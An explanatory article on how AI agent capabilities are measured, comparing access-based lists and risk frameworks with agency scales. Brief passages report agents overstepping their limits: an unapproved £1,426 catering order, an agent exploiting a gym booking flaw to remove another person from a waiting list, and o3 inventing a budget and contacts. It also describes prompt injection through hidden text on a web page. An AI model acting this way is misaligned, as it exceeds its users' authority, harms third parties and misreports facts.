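# Dimensions along which AI agent capabilities are measured

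## Agents, capabilities and what a list of them is for

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over several steps. For example, a system that responds to the request "arrange my trip" by searching for flights, comparing them, filling in the airline's form and paying is an agent, while a chatbot that only answers one question is not. Such agents are now consumer products. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, an agent that can book travel, send email, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reported that by the end of November British restaurants were having trouble managing automated requests for tables.

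People who build, buy or regulate agents want to know how capable they are. A single score is rarely enough, since an agent can be excellent with spreadsheets and poor at negotiating. Researchers, companies and governments have therefore proposed lists of dimensions on which agents can differ by degree, such as skill at using software, finding information, acting in the physical world and handling money. The lists differ considerably, and none is standard. Some of the differences reflect disagreement about agents, but a surprising amount comes from people using the word "capability" for different things or wanting the list for different purposes.

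### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that takes text (often images too) as input and produces more text. The model cannot take actions such as making a booking on its own, so developers add a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs its cycle of acting and observing. A tool is anything the scaffold can operate for the model, such as a search engine, a browser, an email account or a payment service. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

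Suppose an organiser asks an agent to find a room for forty people on a Thursday evening in March, for under £800, and to pay the deposit. The scaffold passes the model this instruction, a description of the available tools and any stored notes, such as a note that one guest uses a wheelchair. The model writes a search request. The scaffold runs it and returns ten results, which completes one turn of the cycle.

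Over the next few turns the model opens the venues' pages, rejects two rooms as too small and settles on a third, whose page does not show whether the date is free. It sends an enquiry. When the reply arrives the next day, the scaffold has to supply a record of the work so far, because the model has no memory of its own between calls. The venue offers the room for £750, with £150 payable by noon. The model compares the offer with the instruction and requests a payment. Depending on its settings, the scaffold sends the request straight to the payment service or first shows the total to the organiser. Once a receipt comes back, the model looks for the venue's confirmation, adds the date to the calendar and reports that the job is done.

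Much of the difficulty comes from what the agent cannot see. The section *Agent Design Space* in David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook (2023) gives a very similar example, a trading agent that books travel. A hotel can fill up after the agent checks it but before the order arrives, and another agent may be trying to book the same room.

Mistakes also carry forward from turn to turn. In 2025 AI Digest, which runs public demonstrations of AI systems, asked a group of models to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 model invented a budget and then began searching for a venue based on it. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* reports that the project took 33 days and at one point relied on a list of 93 email addresses that had never existed. The project ended with an event in a park,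 attended by about 25 people. Those models are well behind today's, but any agent that reads its own earlier output can build on an error in it.

### Capability, access, authority, propensity and autonomy

Now suppose the agent doesn't pay the deposit. It may be unable to use the venue's checkout page because it misreads the date picker or loses its place halfway through the form. In that case it lacks the capability, since a capability is something an agent can do when it has suitable tools and is trying.

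An agent may be able to work a web page perfectly well but be unable to buy anything there because it has no card. What it lacks is access, meaning the tools, accounts, devices and channels an agent actually has. When the payments company Stripe connected Meta's personal agent, Muse, to its digital wallet, Link, it observed that agents could handle increasingly complex tasks but still had difficulty making purchases because e-commerce was designed for human shoppers. With the wallet, Muse can check out at more than a million businesses, and elsewhere Link issues a single-use card that works only for the approved purchase. Connecting the wallet immediately changes what Muse can buy without making the model any more skilful. Access can be lost just as quickly. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to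 Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

An agent with a card may still lack permission to use it. Authority is what an owner, an institution or the law permits an agent to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes it from skill using the example of a research agent that can write a valid order to a stockbroker but has no permission to place one. The same paper argues that instructions in a prompt are not enough to enforce such a limit. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent* describes a case similar to the venue example, in which one of seven agents organising a networking event in Manchester placed a £1,426 catering order without approval. The agent evidently had the skill and the means to order, and the response was to remove some of those means by taking away its email access.

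An agent can have the skill, the payment card and the permission it needs and still choose badly. For example, it might pay a non-refundable deposit when a refundable room was available at the same price. An agent's propensity is what it tends to do when it could do several things. Bad choices can also harm other people. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* describes an agent whose owner wanted a place in a gym class. In August 2026, the agent reportedly exploited a flaw in the booking software and removed someone else from the waiting list.

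Autonomy, finally, is how far an agent acts without human direction or approval. It is partly a setting that somebody chooses, though an agent's skill limits the sensible choices. Two copies of the venue agent can have identical skills, payment cards and spending limits, yet one pays immediately while the other waits for approval. In Muse, a separate system named Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Referring more actions to the user does not necessarily make an agent safer. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Researchers have proposed scales of autonomy levels.

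Not all researchers draw these distinctions the same way. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) counts holding a licence as a capability and lists reasoning under "competencies" instead. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) describes a 1993 vocabulary in which an agent is "capable" if it has the effectors (the parts or means with which it acts) that the task needs. The venue agent without a card is incapable of paying by that definition, but by the definition above it is capable and lacks access. Either usage can work, but two lists that both include "capability to transact" may be measuring different things. A test on live websites that block agents will also report a lack of access as a lack of skill.

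### How to test a capability

Testers usually measure a capability with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. To test booking, a tester might write a hundred requests like the organiser's and build an environment with imitation venue websites, an inbox and a payment service that moves no real money. Every agent then sees the same rooms at the same prices.

The scoring rule needs more care than it seems to. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (Anthropic, 2026) separates the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent may finish by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the venue, the scoring program would check for one booking, on the right date and within budget, with the deposit paid once. An agent that freed the room by cancelling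 another customer's booking would still pass unless the tester also checked the other bookings or read the transcript.

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without a human baseline, so testers also pay people to attempt the tasks under the same conditions. The baseline depends heavily on who they choose, since a professional event organiser and a volunteer who has never booked a room will score very differently. Recording how long the experts take also lets researchers estimate a time horizon, the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate.

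Agents also vary from one attempt to the next, so testers repeat the runs. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. Tessl's summary of Anthropic's guide gives an example with *p* = 75% and three attempts, where the chance is about 98% for at least one success and about 42% for all three. Real attempts are rarely fully independent. An agent that misreads a date picker once will probably misread it again, which moves both figures closer to 75%.

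Results also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and computing time to get an agent's best performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work through a computer's command line, Anthropic found that scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Its engineers concluded that two agents with different resource budgets and time limits "aren't taking the same test". UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reported a similar lesson from earlier rounds of testing by several governments, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". A failure may therefore mean that the agent cannot do the task, or that the tester did not find the setup that would let it succeed. A success is easier to interpret, provided that the scoring is sound and the agent did not see the answers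 in training.

Once the best scores on a benchmark approach the maximum, it no longer separates the best agents from one another. Researchers call this saturation. Developers can still use a saturated benchmark. In the scheme that Tessl summarises, tasks with high pass rates "graduate" into a set that checks whether a new version still handles what the old one did. A benchmark that isn't saturated can still lack construct validity, which means it doesn't measure the ability it is named after. If all hundred imitation venues use the same booking form, a high score may show that an agent has mastered that form but not much about its ability to book.

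### Judging risk and tracking progress

People want lists of dimensions for two main reasons. One is to judge risk. Developers' safety frameworks increasingly rely on "if-then" commitments, which require a developer to apply safeguards set out in advance if a model reaches a defined capability threshold. This finding comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), as summarised in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. The other reason is to let forecasters, investors and governments track how quickly agents are improving.

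Assessing risk and tracking progress require different measurements of the same agent. Suppose the venue agent succeeds on 75% of attempts, and the worry is that a fraudster will use it to place bookings with stolen cards. The fraudster can try three times and needs only one success, so the relevant figure for risk is nearer 98%. A careful assessor would also allow better tools, more computing time and a cleverer scaffold, because the fraudster may have them and a risk assessment should cover the worst plausible case. Someone tracking progress wants the 75% figure, measured with last year's tasks, scaffold and budget. If the scaffold changed, nobody could tell how much of a rise came from the model. Keeping the old scaffold in a risk assessment, however, would understate what the fraudster can do today.

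The same tension affects the choice of entries. Judging risk requires a new entry whenever a new route to harm appears, but each addition breaks the comparison with earlier years. For tracking progress, it helps to keep the old entries, including some that no longer worry anyone.

Harm depends on what agents actually do, so risk assessors may also question whether to measure capability at all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the less a deployer knows about the conditions of use, the more its evaluation "has to fall back on capability". An organisation that controls every agent in a system can simulate those conditions and directly test propensity, or what the agents tend to do. One that releases an agent into an open environment cannot list the other agents it will meet, and earlier test results become outdated as conditions change. Relying on capability probably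 overstates the danger from agents that have no payment card and no permission, but a missing card gives little protection when a user can connect a wallet in minutes.

The purposes also can't be fully separated. An if-then commitment binds a developer only if the threshold remains stable, and it protects people only if testing brings out everything the model can do. Both purposes also face what the *International AI Safety Report* calls an "evaluation gap". Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes it as saying that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

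### What makes a list good

Researchers described agents by dimensions long before language models existed. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook presented an agent as something that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Bent credits the book with further marks of an agent, including persisting over time, adapting to change and pursuing goals. Poole and Mackworth give ten dimensions. Six concern how the agent thinks: whether its design divides into modules, how it represents the world, whether it learns or starts with its knowledge, how far ahead it plans, whether it allows for its own limited computing power, and whether it reasons while acting or only beforehand. Three concern its situation: whether it can observe everything relevant, whether its actions have certain effects, and whether it must consider other agents. The last is whether it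 has simple goals or preferences that it must trade off. All ten describe an agent's design and the problem it faces. The venue agent would have the same position on most of them whether or not it succeeded in booking good rooms.

Five tests help in judging any such list. The textbook's ten dimensions are a reasonable first list to test, although they were intended for designers.

The first test is coverage, whether the list leaves out something that matters. *Agent Design Space* offers only "a coarse division" and mentions many other design choices. The second is separateness, whether an agent could improve on one entry without improving on another. The textbook says its dimensions "interact in complex ways". Some interaction is harmless (height and weight are correlated, and doctors record both), but if two entries always rise together, the list counts one thing twice. The third is measurability,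 whether two testers could turn an entry into tasks and a scoring rule and get similar results. "Planning horizon" might pass this test, with work. "Representation" is something an engineer identifies by examining an agent's design, and in a large language model it is hard to identify even that way.

Another test is stability over time, or whether an entry will mean the same thing in several years. The textbook's terms are stable because they do not depend on any particular technology, whereas "can operate a web browser" will stop being useful if shops start dealing with agents through direct software connections. The last test is relevance to harm, or whether more of a capability makes some kind of damage more likely or more severe. An agent that plans further ahead could plausibly do more damage, but it is hard to think of a case where an agent hurt someone by reasoning in terms of relations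 instead of states.

No list is likely to do well on all five. Adding entries for coverage tends to produce overlap, and updating the list for new kinds of harm makes it less stable. How much each failing matters depends on the reader. Regulators mostly need entries that are closely related to harm, while a forecaster can accept one that isn't if it will still mean the same thing in 2030.

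## Lists of what an agent can act on

A regulator who wants entries closely tied to harm could list what an agent can reach and operate. The list can cover physical devices, digital environments such as desktops and websites, the software inside them, sources of information, money, and the authority to sign a contract or otherwise commit someone. For the venue agent, it would include the search engine, browser, inbox, calendar and payment service, but not how well the agent chooses rooms.

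### The case for starting with access

Access is easy to observe. An engineer can check whether the venue agent has a payment card by reading the scaffold's settings, whereas checking whether it negotiates well takes a benchmark, a human baseline and repeated runs. People can also switch access off, so it was simple to take away the Manchester catering agent's email, though nobody could quickly have improved its judgement. Each kind of access is also linked to particular harms. A payment card can lead to unwanted purchases, a database to deleted records, and a public account to statements that the owner never approved.

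Finding that an agent lacks access is also more informative than finding that it lacks skill. An agent may fail a skill test only because of weak elicitation, but an agent with no card, no bank login and no contact with anybody who has them cannot spend money, however clever it is. Access therefore limits the damage an agent can do, while a skill test cannot establish such a limit. Agents can sometimes get around the limit, though. An agent with only email can ask a colleague to pay, and the gym-booking agent reportedly got in through a software flaw.

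Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, add practical reasons for listing actions rather than individual tools. Several competing products offer web search, while a single connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, lets an agent do many different things. An organisation that wrote separate rules for every tool would soon have inconsistent or obsolete rules. Listing actions also lets it concentrate on the agents that can do more. People without technical training can follow the reasoning, which matters because the person who knows what a wrong payment would cost often works in the finance department.

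### The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework

Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They designed the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework (ARC) for central teams that oversee many agents and cannot keep writing a custom risk assessment for each one.

ARC divides an agentic system into three elements. Components are a single agent's language model, instructions, tools and memory. Design covers how agents connect to one another, what permissions each has and how people monitor them. Capabilities are the "actions that the agentic system can autonomously execute" with the tools and resources available to it. ARC lists 13 capabilities in three groups. The cognitive group covers the agent's internal "thinking" skills, the interaction group covers its dealings with people and outside systems, and the operational group covers its work inside its own computing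 environment.

| Group | Capability | What it covers | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning and goal management | Turning a broad instruction into steps and adjusting them | A plan that overlooks safety |
| Cognitive | Agent delegation | Giving subtasks to other agents | A task goes to an agent that lacks the skill or permission |
| Cognitive | Tool use | Choosing the best tool for a subtask | The wrong tool, with side effects |
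| Interaction | Natural language communication | Conversing with people and writing documents | None of its own |
| Interaction | Multimodal understanding and generation | Taking in or producing images, audio or video | Fabricated or copyrighted content |
| Interaction | Official communication | Publishing messages for an organisation without human oversight | A promise the organisation cannot keep |
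| Interaction | Business transactions | Exchanging money, services or commitments | A payment beyond the agent's limits |
| Interaction | Internet and search access | Looking things up online | Hidden instructions on a malicious website |
| Interaction | Computer use | Moving the mouse, clicking and typing | Disclosure of private data on the screen |
| Interaction | Other programmatic interfaces | Exchanging data directly with other software | Misuse of an unfamiliar interface |
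| Operational | Code execution | Writing, running and debugging programs | Code with security holes |
| Operational | File and data management | Creating, reading and changing files and databases | Deleted or overwritten records |
| Operational | System management | Changing settings, computing resources and access controls | A misconfigured system |

Some boundaries between entries are clearer than others. GovTech Singapore's *Capabilities*, a web page with an example for each entry, defines internet access as covering only outside resources, so an agent that searches a company's private documents falls under a different entry. But an agent that buys something by clicking through an online checkout is browsing the internet, using a computer and making a transaction. The entry for natural language communication has no risks of its own, but the paper's assessment of a text-only research agent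 includes the risks listed under multimodal generation.

To get from a capability to a safeguard, a team using ARC first considers three failure modes: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. The team then matches the failure to a hazard, the kind of harm that results. Four hazards concern security, such as a data breach, and five concern safety, such as physical harm to a user. Each combination that makes sense becomes an entry in a risk register. The draft register has 46 entries. Eighteen come from components and design and form a baseline for every agent, while the other 28 depend on the agent's capabilities.

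Next, the team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets aside those below a threshold the organisation has chosen. Each remaining risk comes with recommended controls at three levels: those the organisation must adopt, those it should adopt or adapt, and those that suit high-risk systems. Finally, the team judges whether the risk left after applying the controls is acceptable.

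Suppose the venue agent now works for a company's events team. It needs planning, tool use, internet access, computer use for the booking forms, and business transactions. It also needs official communication, because it writes to venues in the company's name and nobody reads the emails first.

The register lists two risks under business transactions, one of which is a payment the company never authorised. This could happen if the agent misreads a price per person as the total, if a venue's web page contains hidden text instructing AI agents to pick the premium package (an attack called prompt injection), or if the payment service times out and the agent pays twice. Although the framework has an entry on transactions, none of its nine hazards is financial loss, so the team would probably have to file this risk under unauthorised control.

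If the company's card has a £200 limit, the team might score the risk 2 for impact and 4 for likelihood. The paper's research agent has thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so by that standard the team could set this risk aside. With a £50,000 limit, the impact might rise to 4 and the risk would meet both thresholds, even though the agent would be no more careless. The register's controls for transactions include asking the user to confirm each one, seeking a second confirmation through another channel for suspicious ones, running fraud checks, and limiting the agent to proposing payments, which a separate program carries out. Some risk would remain because employees may start confirming payments without checking them.

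Khoo and Foo's examples show how the workload grows. Their research agent has three capabilities and 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass the threshold and lead to 17 controls. Their coding agent has seven capabilities and 48 applicable risks, of which 25 pass, partly because the coding company sets a lower threshold. The counts seem to come from another version of the register, because the printed one stops at 46. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated ARC empirically, so it is unknown whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

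### Three other lists

*AI Agents in Action* (May 2026), which the World Economic Forum wrote with the consultancy Capgemini, separates skill from permission more fully. Its premise is that organisations can increasingly describe what an agent can do but lack a consistent way to decide what it may do. The Forum proposes the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a document that an organisation writes for each deployment. The same agent gets a second profile if another department uses it for different work.

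A profile has seven sections:

- the agent's identity and scope
- its operating context
- its authority, and the events with serious consequences
- the technical controls
- the evidence from evaluations
- monitoring, incidents and changes
- sign-offs and dates for review

The authority profile is the part most like a list of capabilities. It sets permissions for reading, writing, communicating externally, exporting data, taking financial actions and changing identities, along with limits on resources such as spending. The organisation also sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For the venue agent, reading websites might be permitted, paying a deposit conditional on approval, and signing a contract prohibited. When one agent calls on another, the second can use only the permissions that both hold. A coordinating agent that cannot pay deposits therefore cannot get one paid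 by asking the venue agent.

In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, Duet of the Forum illustrates the need for such a profile with two agents from the startup Andon Labs. Mona, which runs a café in Stockholm, ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match its menu. Luna, which runs a shop in San Francisco, struggled to set prices that fitted demand. Duet calls these governance failures caused by unclear boundaries and too little oversight. That seems only half right, because a spending limit would have made Mona's order smaller, but the ingredients still would not have matched the menu.

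*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of the AI Agent Index, describes 30 agents that the public could use by the end of 2025, selected from 95 candidates. Twelve are chat applications, 13 are platforms for business workflows and five work mainly through a browser. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, covering the product, the company, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interactions with other systems, and safety. They relied on public information and correspondence with developers, and ran no tests of their own.

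The "action space" field records the tools an agent can use to change things and whether it can affect the real world without human approval. The entries depend heavily on the type of product. All five browser agents click, type and navigate on web pages, while eight of the 13 business platforms work through connections to customer records. Four agents edit files and run commands. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, so what they can reach is open-ended.

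Access was much better documented than safety. Developers had published nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries (eight fields for each of 30 agents), and 25 agents had no published results from internal safety tests. The Index also offers some evidence that people can observe access reliably. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the team settled discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350. However, the reviewers were checking existing answers, and two people working separately would probably have disagreed more often.

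Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, collected 102 products marketed as agents to ordinary users and sorted their advertised uses into three categories: orchestration (operating other software), creation and insight. A product could fall into more than one category.

| Advertised capability | Products out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Information retrieval | 98 |
| Recommendations | 44 |
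| Automation | 36 |
| Data analysis | 31 |
| Writing | 25 |
| Direct control of an interface | 18 |
| Synthesis | 17 |
| Evaluation | 6 |
| Websites and apps | 3 |
| Audio, presentations, images, personalisation | 2 each |

The gap between 98 products for information retrieval and two for audio is weak evidence of how well agents handle sound. Companies may sell most audio software under some other name, and the count doesn't distinguish skilful products from poor ones. Shome and colleagues deliberately counted a broad range of products as agents, including Netflix's recommendations and Spotify's AI DJ, because they wanted to know how the industry uses the word. Their count is a good guide to what buyers have been led to expect.

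### Where the entries come from

These lists draw on permissions, products and expert judgement, and each source leaves out different things.

Most of an ACAP's content comes from permissions. The organisation lists the agent's accounts, tools and data, and what the agent may do with each. This list can be very precise, but it omits whatever the people who granted the access overlooked. For example, the line "May use the browser" in a settings file can cover every website where the owner is still logged in.

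Surveys of products describe things that exist, but they favour what companies sell and publicise. Staufer and colleagues required a minimum level of public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer prominent in AI policy, and they left out specialised agents and agents used only inside companies. Neither survey would include a fraudster's home-made agent, though it might matter most to a risk assessor.

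The results also depend on how researchers choose and sort the products. Of the Index's 30 agents, 12 (40%) are advertised for research and information synthesis, whereas information retrieval reaches 96% in the count by Shome and colleagues. The categories differ slightly, but the samples differ more because the Index included only agents that can change their environment, which rules out many products that only look things up.

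Experts can list an action before anybody sells a product that performs it, but their lists may reflect their own institution's concerns. ARC has a separate entry for official communication, which makes sense for a government agency that writes to citizens and courts. Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping only risks that research or case studies support. That excludes speculation, but also any new kind of accident until it has happened or a researcher has demonstrated it.

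None of the four lists has a separate entry for physical action, even though agents can obviously operate devices. ARC mentions devices only in its description of tools, and Shome and colleagues place Volkswagen's in-car assistant under direct control of an interface. Most likely, the people who compiled the lists were thinking about office work. Legal standing gets only slightly more attention. The Forum notes that agents lack clear legal status, and its profile covers commitments they make on someone else's behalf.

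### Mixing skill with access

The main objection to these lists is that they mix what an agent is good at with what somebody has connected it to. ARC is the clearest case, since it lists planning, which is a skill, alongside internet access, which depends largely on a connection. Some of its entries also depend on autonomy or authority. Official communication applies only when no human oversees the message, and business transactions take place "within authorized limits". If the events team assigns somebody to check the venue agent's emails, the agent no longer has the official communication capability, even though it writes as well as before.

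The distinction between skill and access matters because the two can push risk in opposite directions. More access generally means more ways to do damage. More skill makes deliberate misuse more effective, but it also prevents accidents, and ARC's own register lists insufficient model capability as a risk. Khoo and colleagues write that systems with more capabilities are "inherently riskier", which is plausible for connections to bank accounts but much less so for planning. The number of entries also cannot measure progress, since a weak model with ten connections would score higher than a strong one with three.

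The lists also go out of date quickly. An earlier version of ARC on GovTech's website lists 15 capabilities, including communication between agents and reasoning, which the paper's list of 13 leaves out. Only nine of the Index's 45 fields are unchanged from the 2024 edition, and 16 are new. Entries for actions, such as business transactions, tend to last longer than entries for techniques, such as computer use.

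Defenders of these lists can reply that deployers must decide what an agent can access, such as the company's payment card, whatever its benchmark scores. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether "business transactions" is really a capability, as long as the list leads deployers to make that decision before the agent starts work. It also matters less that a list goes out of date if people expect to revise it. The World Economic Forum wants each change to an agent's tools or authority recorded as a new version of its profile.

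The reply works for deployers, but not for a forecaster who wants to compare this year's agents with last year's. Even deployers need to know more than what an agent can access, because ARC's likelihood score depends partly on how often the agent makes mistakes, which a list of its connections doesn't show. To judge whether a £200 limit is cautious or reckless, the events team has to find out how often the agent pays for the wrong room.

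## Lists of the properties that make a system an agent

The venue agent and a driverless taxi have almost no tools in common, so we can't compare them by listing what each can access. Some researchers therefore describe agents by general properties, such as how complicated a goal they can pursue or how much they do without help. The main advantage of these properties is that they stay relevant as technology changes, because people will still care how far an agent acts on its own. A regulator could also use one set of scales to decide how closely to supervise a trading program, a robot and a personal assistant.

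### Agency as a matter of degree

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination, instead of defining an agent. Each is a matter of degree. Underspecification means the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so. Directness of impact means its actions affect the world with no person in between. Goal-directedness means it acts as if designed to achieve a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning means it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions about the distant future.

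Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. A person using a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers, follow up the bibliographies and write the document, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. Chan and colleagues wanted to counter the assumption that developers fully control what their systems do, though they insist that people remain responsible for any harm. They also separate agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but not agents. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of tools and products, used the same four characteristics to describe what counts as an agentic system.

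Also in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, divided "agenticness" into four components:

- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve.
- Environmental complexity depends on such things as how many tools, subject areas and interested parties the work involves, and how long it takes.
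- Adaptability is how well the system copes with surprises. Human customer-service staff have more of it than a program that follows fixed rules.
- Independent execution is how reliably the system achieves its goals with little supervision.

The components of agenticness that Shavit and colleagues list overlap with performance and generality, although they say agenticness is distinct from both. A wide range of goals is a form of generality, and "reliably" describes performance. They also rank a program that plays every board game expertly above one that plays only chess, because it can succeed in more environments.

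### Four dimensions from seven definitions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made generality a separate dimension in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (preprint April 2025, with a version in *Nature* in August 2026). They compared seven definitions of an AI agent, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 definition in terms of sensors and effectors to descriptions of language-model agents from 2023 and 2024. They looked for common elements, quoted the phrases that supported each one, and arrived at four dimensions: autonomy (acting without external direction or control), efficacy (perceiving an environment and having an effect on it), goal complexity and generality.

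The definitions support some of these dimensions better than others. All seven clearly involve doing something in an environment, which supports efficacy. The phrase that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote from the 1995 definition is about acting through effectors and doesn't mention a goal. They acknowledge that some of the definitions leave out generality, and they justify including it by researchers' long interest in general AI. Several definitions also mention acting over an extended time, which isn't one of the four dimensions. The four are a sensible selection, but other researchers could have chosen differently from the same seven definitions.

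Three of the dimensions have levels from 0 to 5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the autonomy levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Does a single task alone | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
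| 2 | Does a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Splits a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several kinds of task, such as linguistic and logical ones |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Most areas of human cognitive work |
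| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

An agent's efficacy depends on how much it can change and whether its environment is simulated, mediated or physical. Constrained agents have few actions or small, local effects. Intermediate agents can make substantial, lasting changes, and comprehensive agents have nearly full control. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, the agent acts directly on tangible objects.

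| Environment | Agent only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mediated | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Among agents that do more than observe, each step down or to the right in the matrix adds one point. An agent with complete control of a simulated world therefore gets the same efficacy score, 3, as a robot that can make only small changes to the real world, which is hard to accept if the score is meant to track risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as a heuristic and acknowledge that the weights may need adjusting.

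### Profiles of four systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the set of four scores an agentic profile. They worked out profiles for four systems, all of which are now old.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, chooses its moves alone, but people start and end the games and deal with technical problems. It can affect only a simulated board, and it has one goal, winning, which takes a long sequence of moves. ChatGPT-3.5 covers many more subjects, but it needs a person to begin each task and check the result, and it affects the world only by influencing the people who read its answers.

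Claude 3.5 Sonnet is as general as ChatGPT-3.5 but scores a point higher on everything else, because it can operate a browser and other software, carry out longer sequences of actions and coordinate several objectives. A Waymo car drives without a human driver, though it may ask remote staff for help in unusual situations. It has to balance safety, speed and comfort in real traffic, but it can only drive.

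The profiles are most useful when the dimensions rank systems differently. An overall ranking would hide that Waymo is less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but far more able to injure someone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also connect each dimension to a different decision. Autonomy affects how closely people should monitor the agent, and efficacy affects how strict the safety requirements should be. More complex goals make it harder to check that the agent is doing what people want. A tester can compare an agent's summary with one written by a person, but has no such reference for a plan with many trade-offs. Generality helps determine whether rules for one industry are enough.

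Some of the scores are debatable. Level 3 of goal complexity requires an agent to split a complex goal into subgoals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5 at this level but say it lacks the reasoning to split up sufficiently complex goals. AlphaGo scores lower, although it beat the best human players, because the scale measures how a goal is structured, not how hard it is to achieve. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest the time a task takes a person as one possible measure of complexity.

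The profiles are open to the same objection as lists of access, because they mix skill with what the system is connected to. Goal complexity and generality are mostly skills, whereas efficacy depends heavily on tools and surroundings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the same model can have very different profiles in different deployments, so a profile describes a deployed system rather than a model. They recommend reassessing agents regularly.

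### Payments and observers in the efficacy matrix

Suppose the venue agent pays the £150 deposit through a payment service, and no person checks or carries out the order. The environment isn't simulated, because the money is real. It isn't mediated, because a mediated agent acts only through people. It is physical only if a bank balance counts as a tangible object.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel clearly had such cases in mind, since they introduce efficacy by contrasting an AI financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The first adviser fits the mediated row, but the second doesn't clearly fit any row. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also hard to classify. They treat its environment as mainly mediated, but add that it can affect the world more directly by sending requests to other software.

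*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) avoids the gap by listing live digital services separately from software replicas, simulated worlds, shared social processes and physical systems. A fourth row in the matrix would show where payments belong, but not how many points they should get, because a refundable deposit and an irreversible transfer of a company's savings can go through the same service. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention speed, scale and reversibility as possible additions, and these probably matter more for payments than the type of environment does.

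Another problem is that an agent that only observes scores zero however much it learns. After a year of reading a company's email, it might know the passwords, the plans for redundancies and which employees are in debt. A score of zero is defensible as long as the agent tells nobody. Once it reports to a manager, it becomes a mediated agent, and the damage it can do depends on what it learned while it scored zero.

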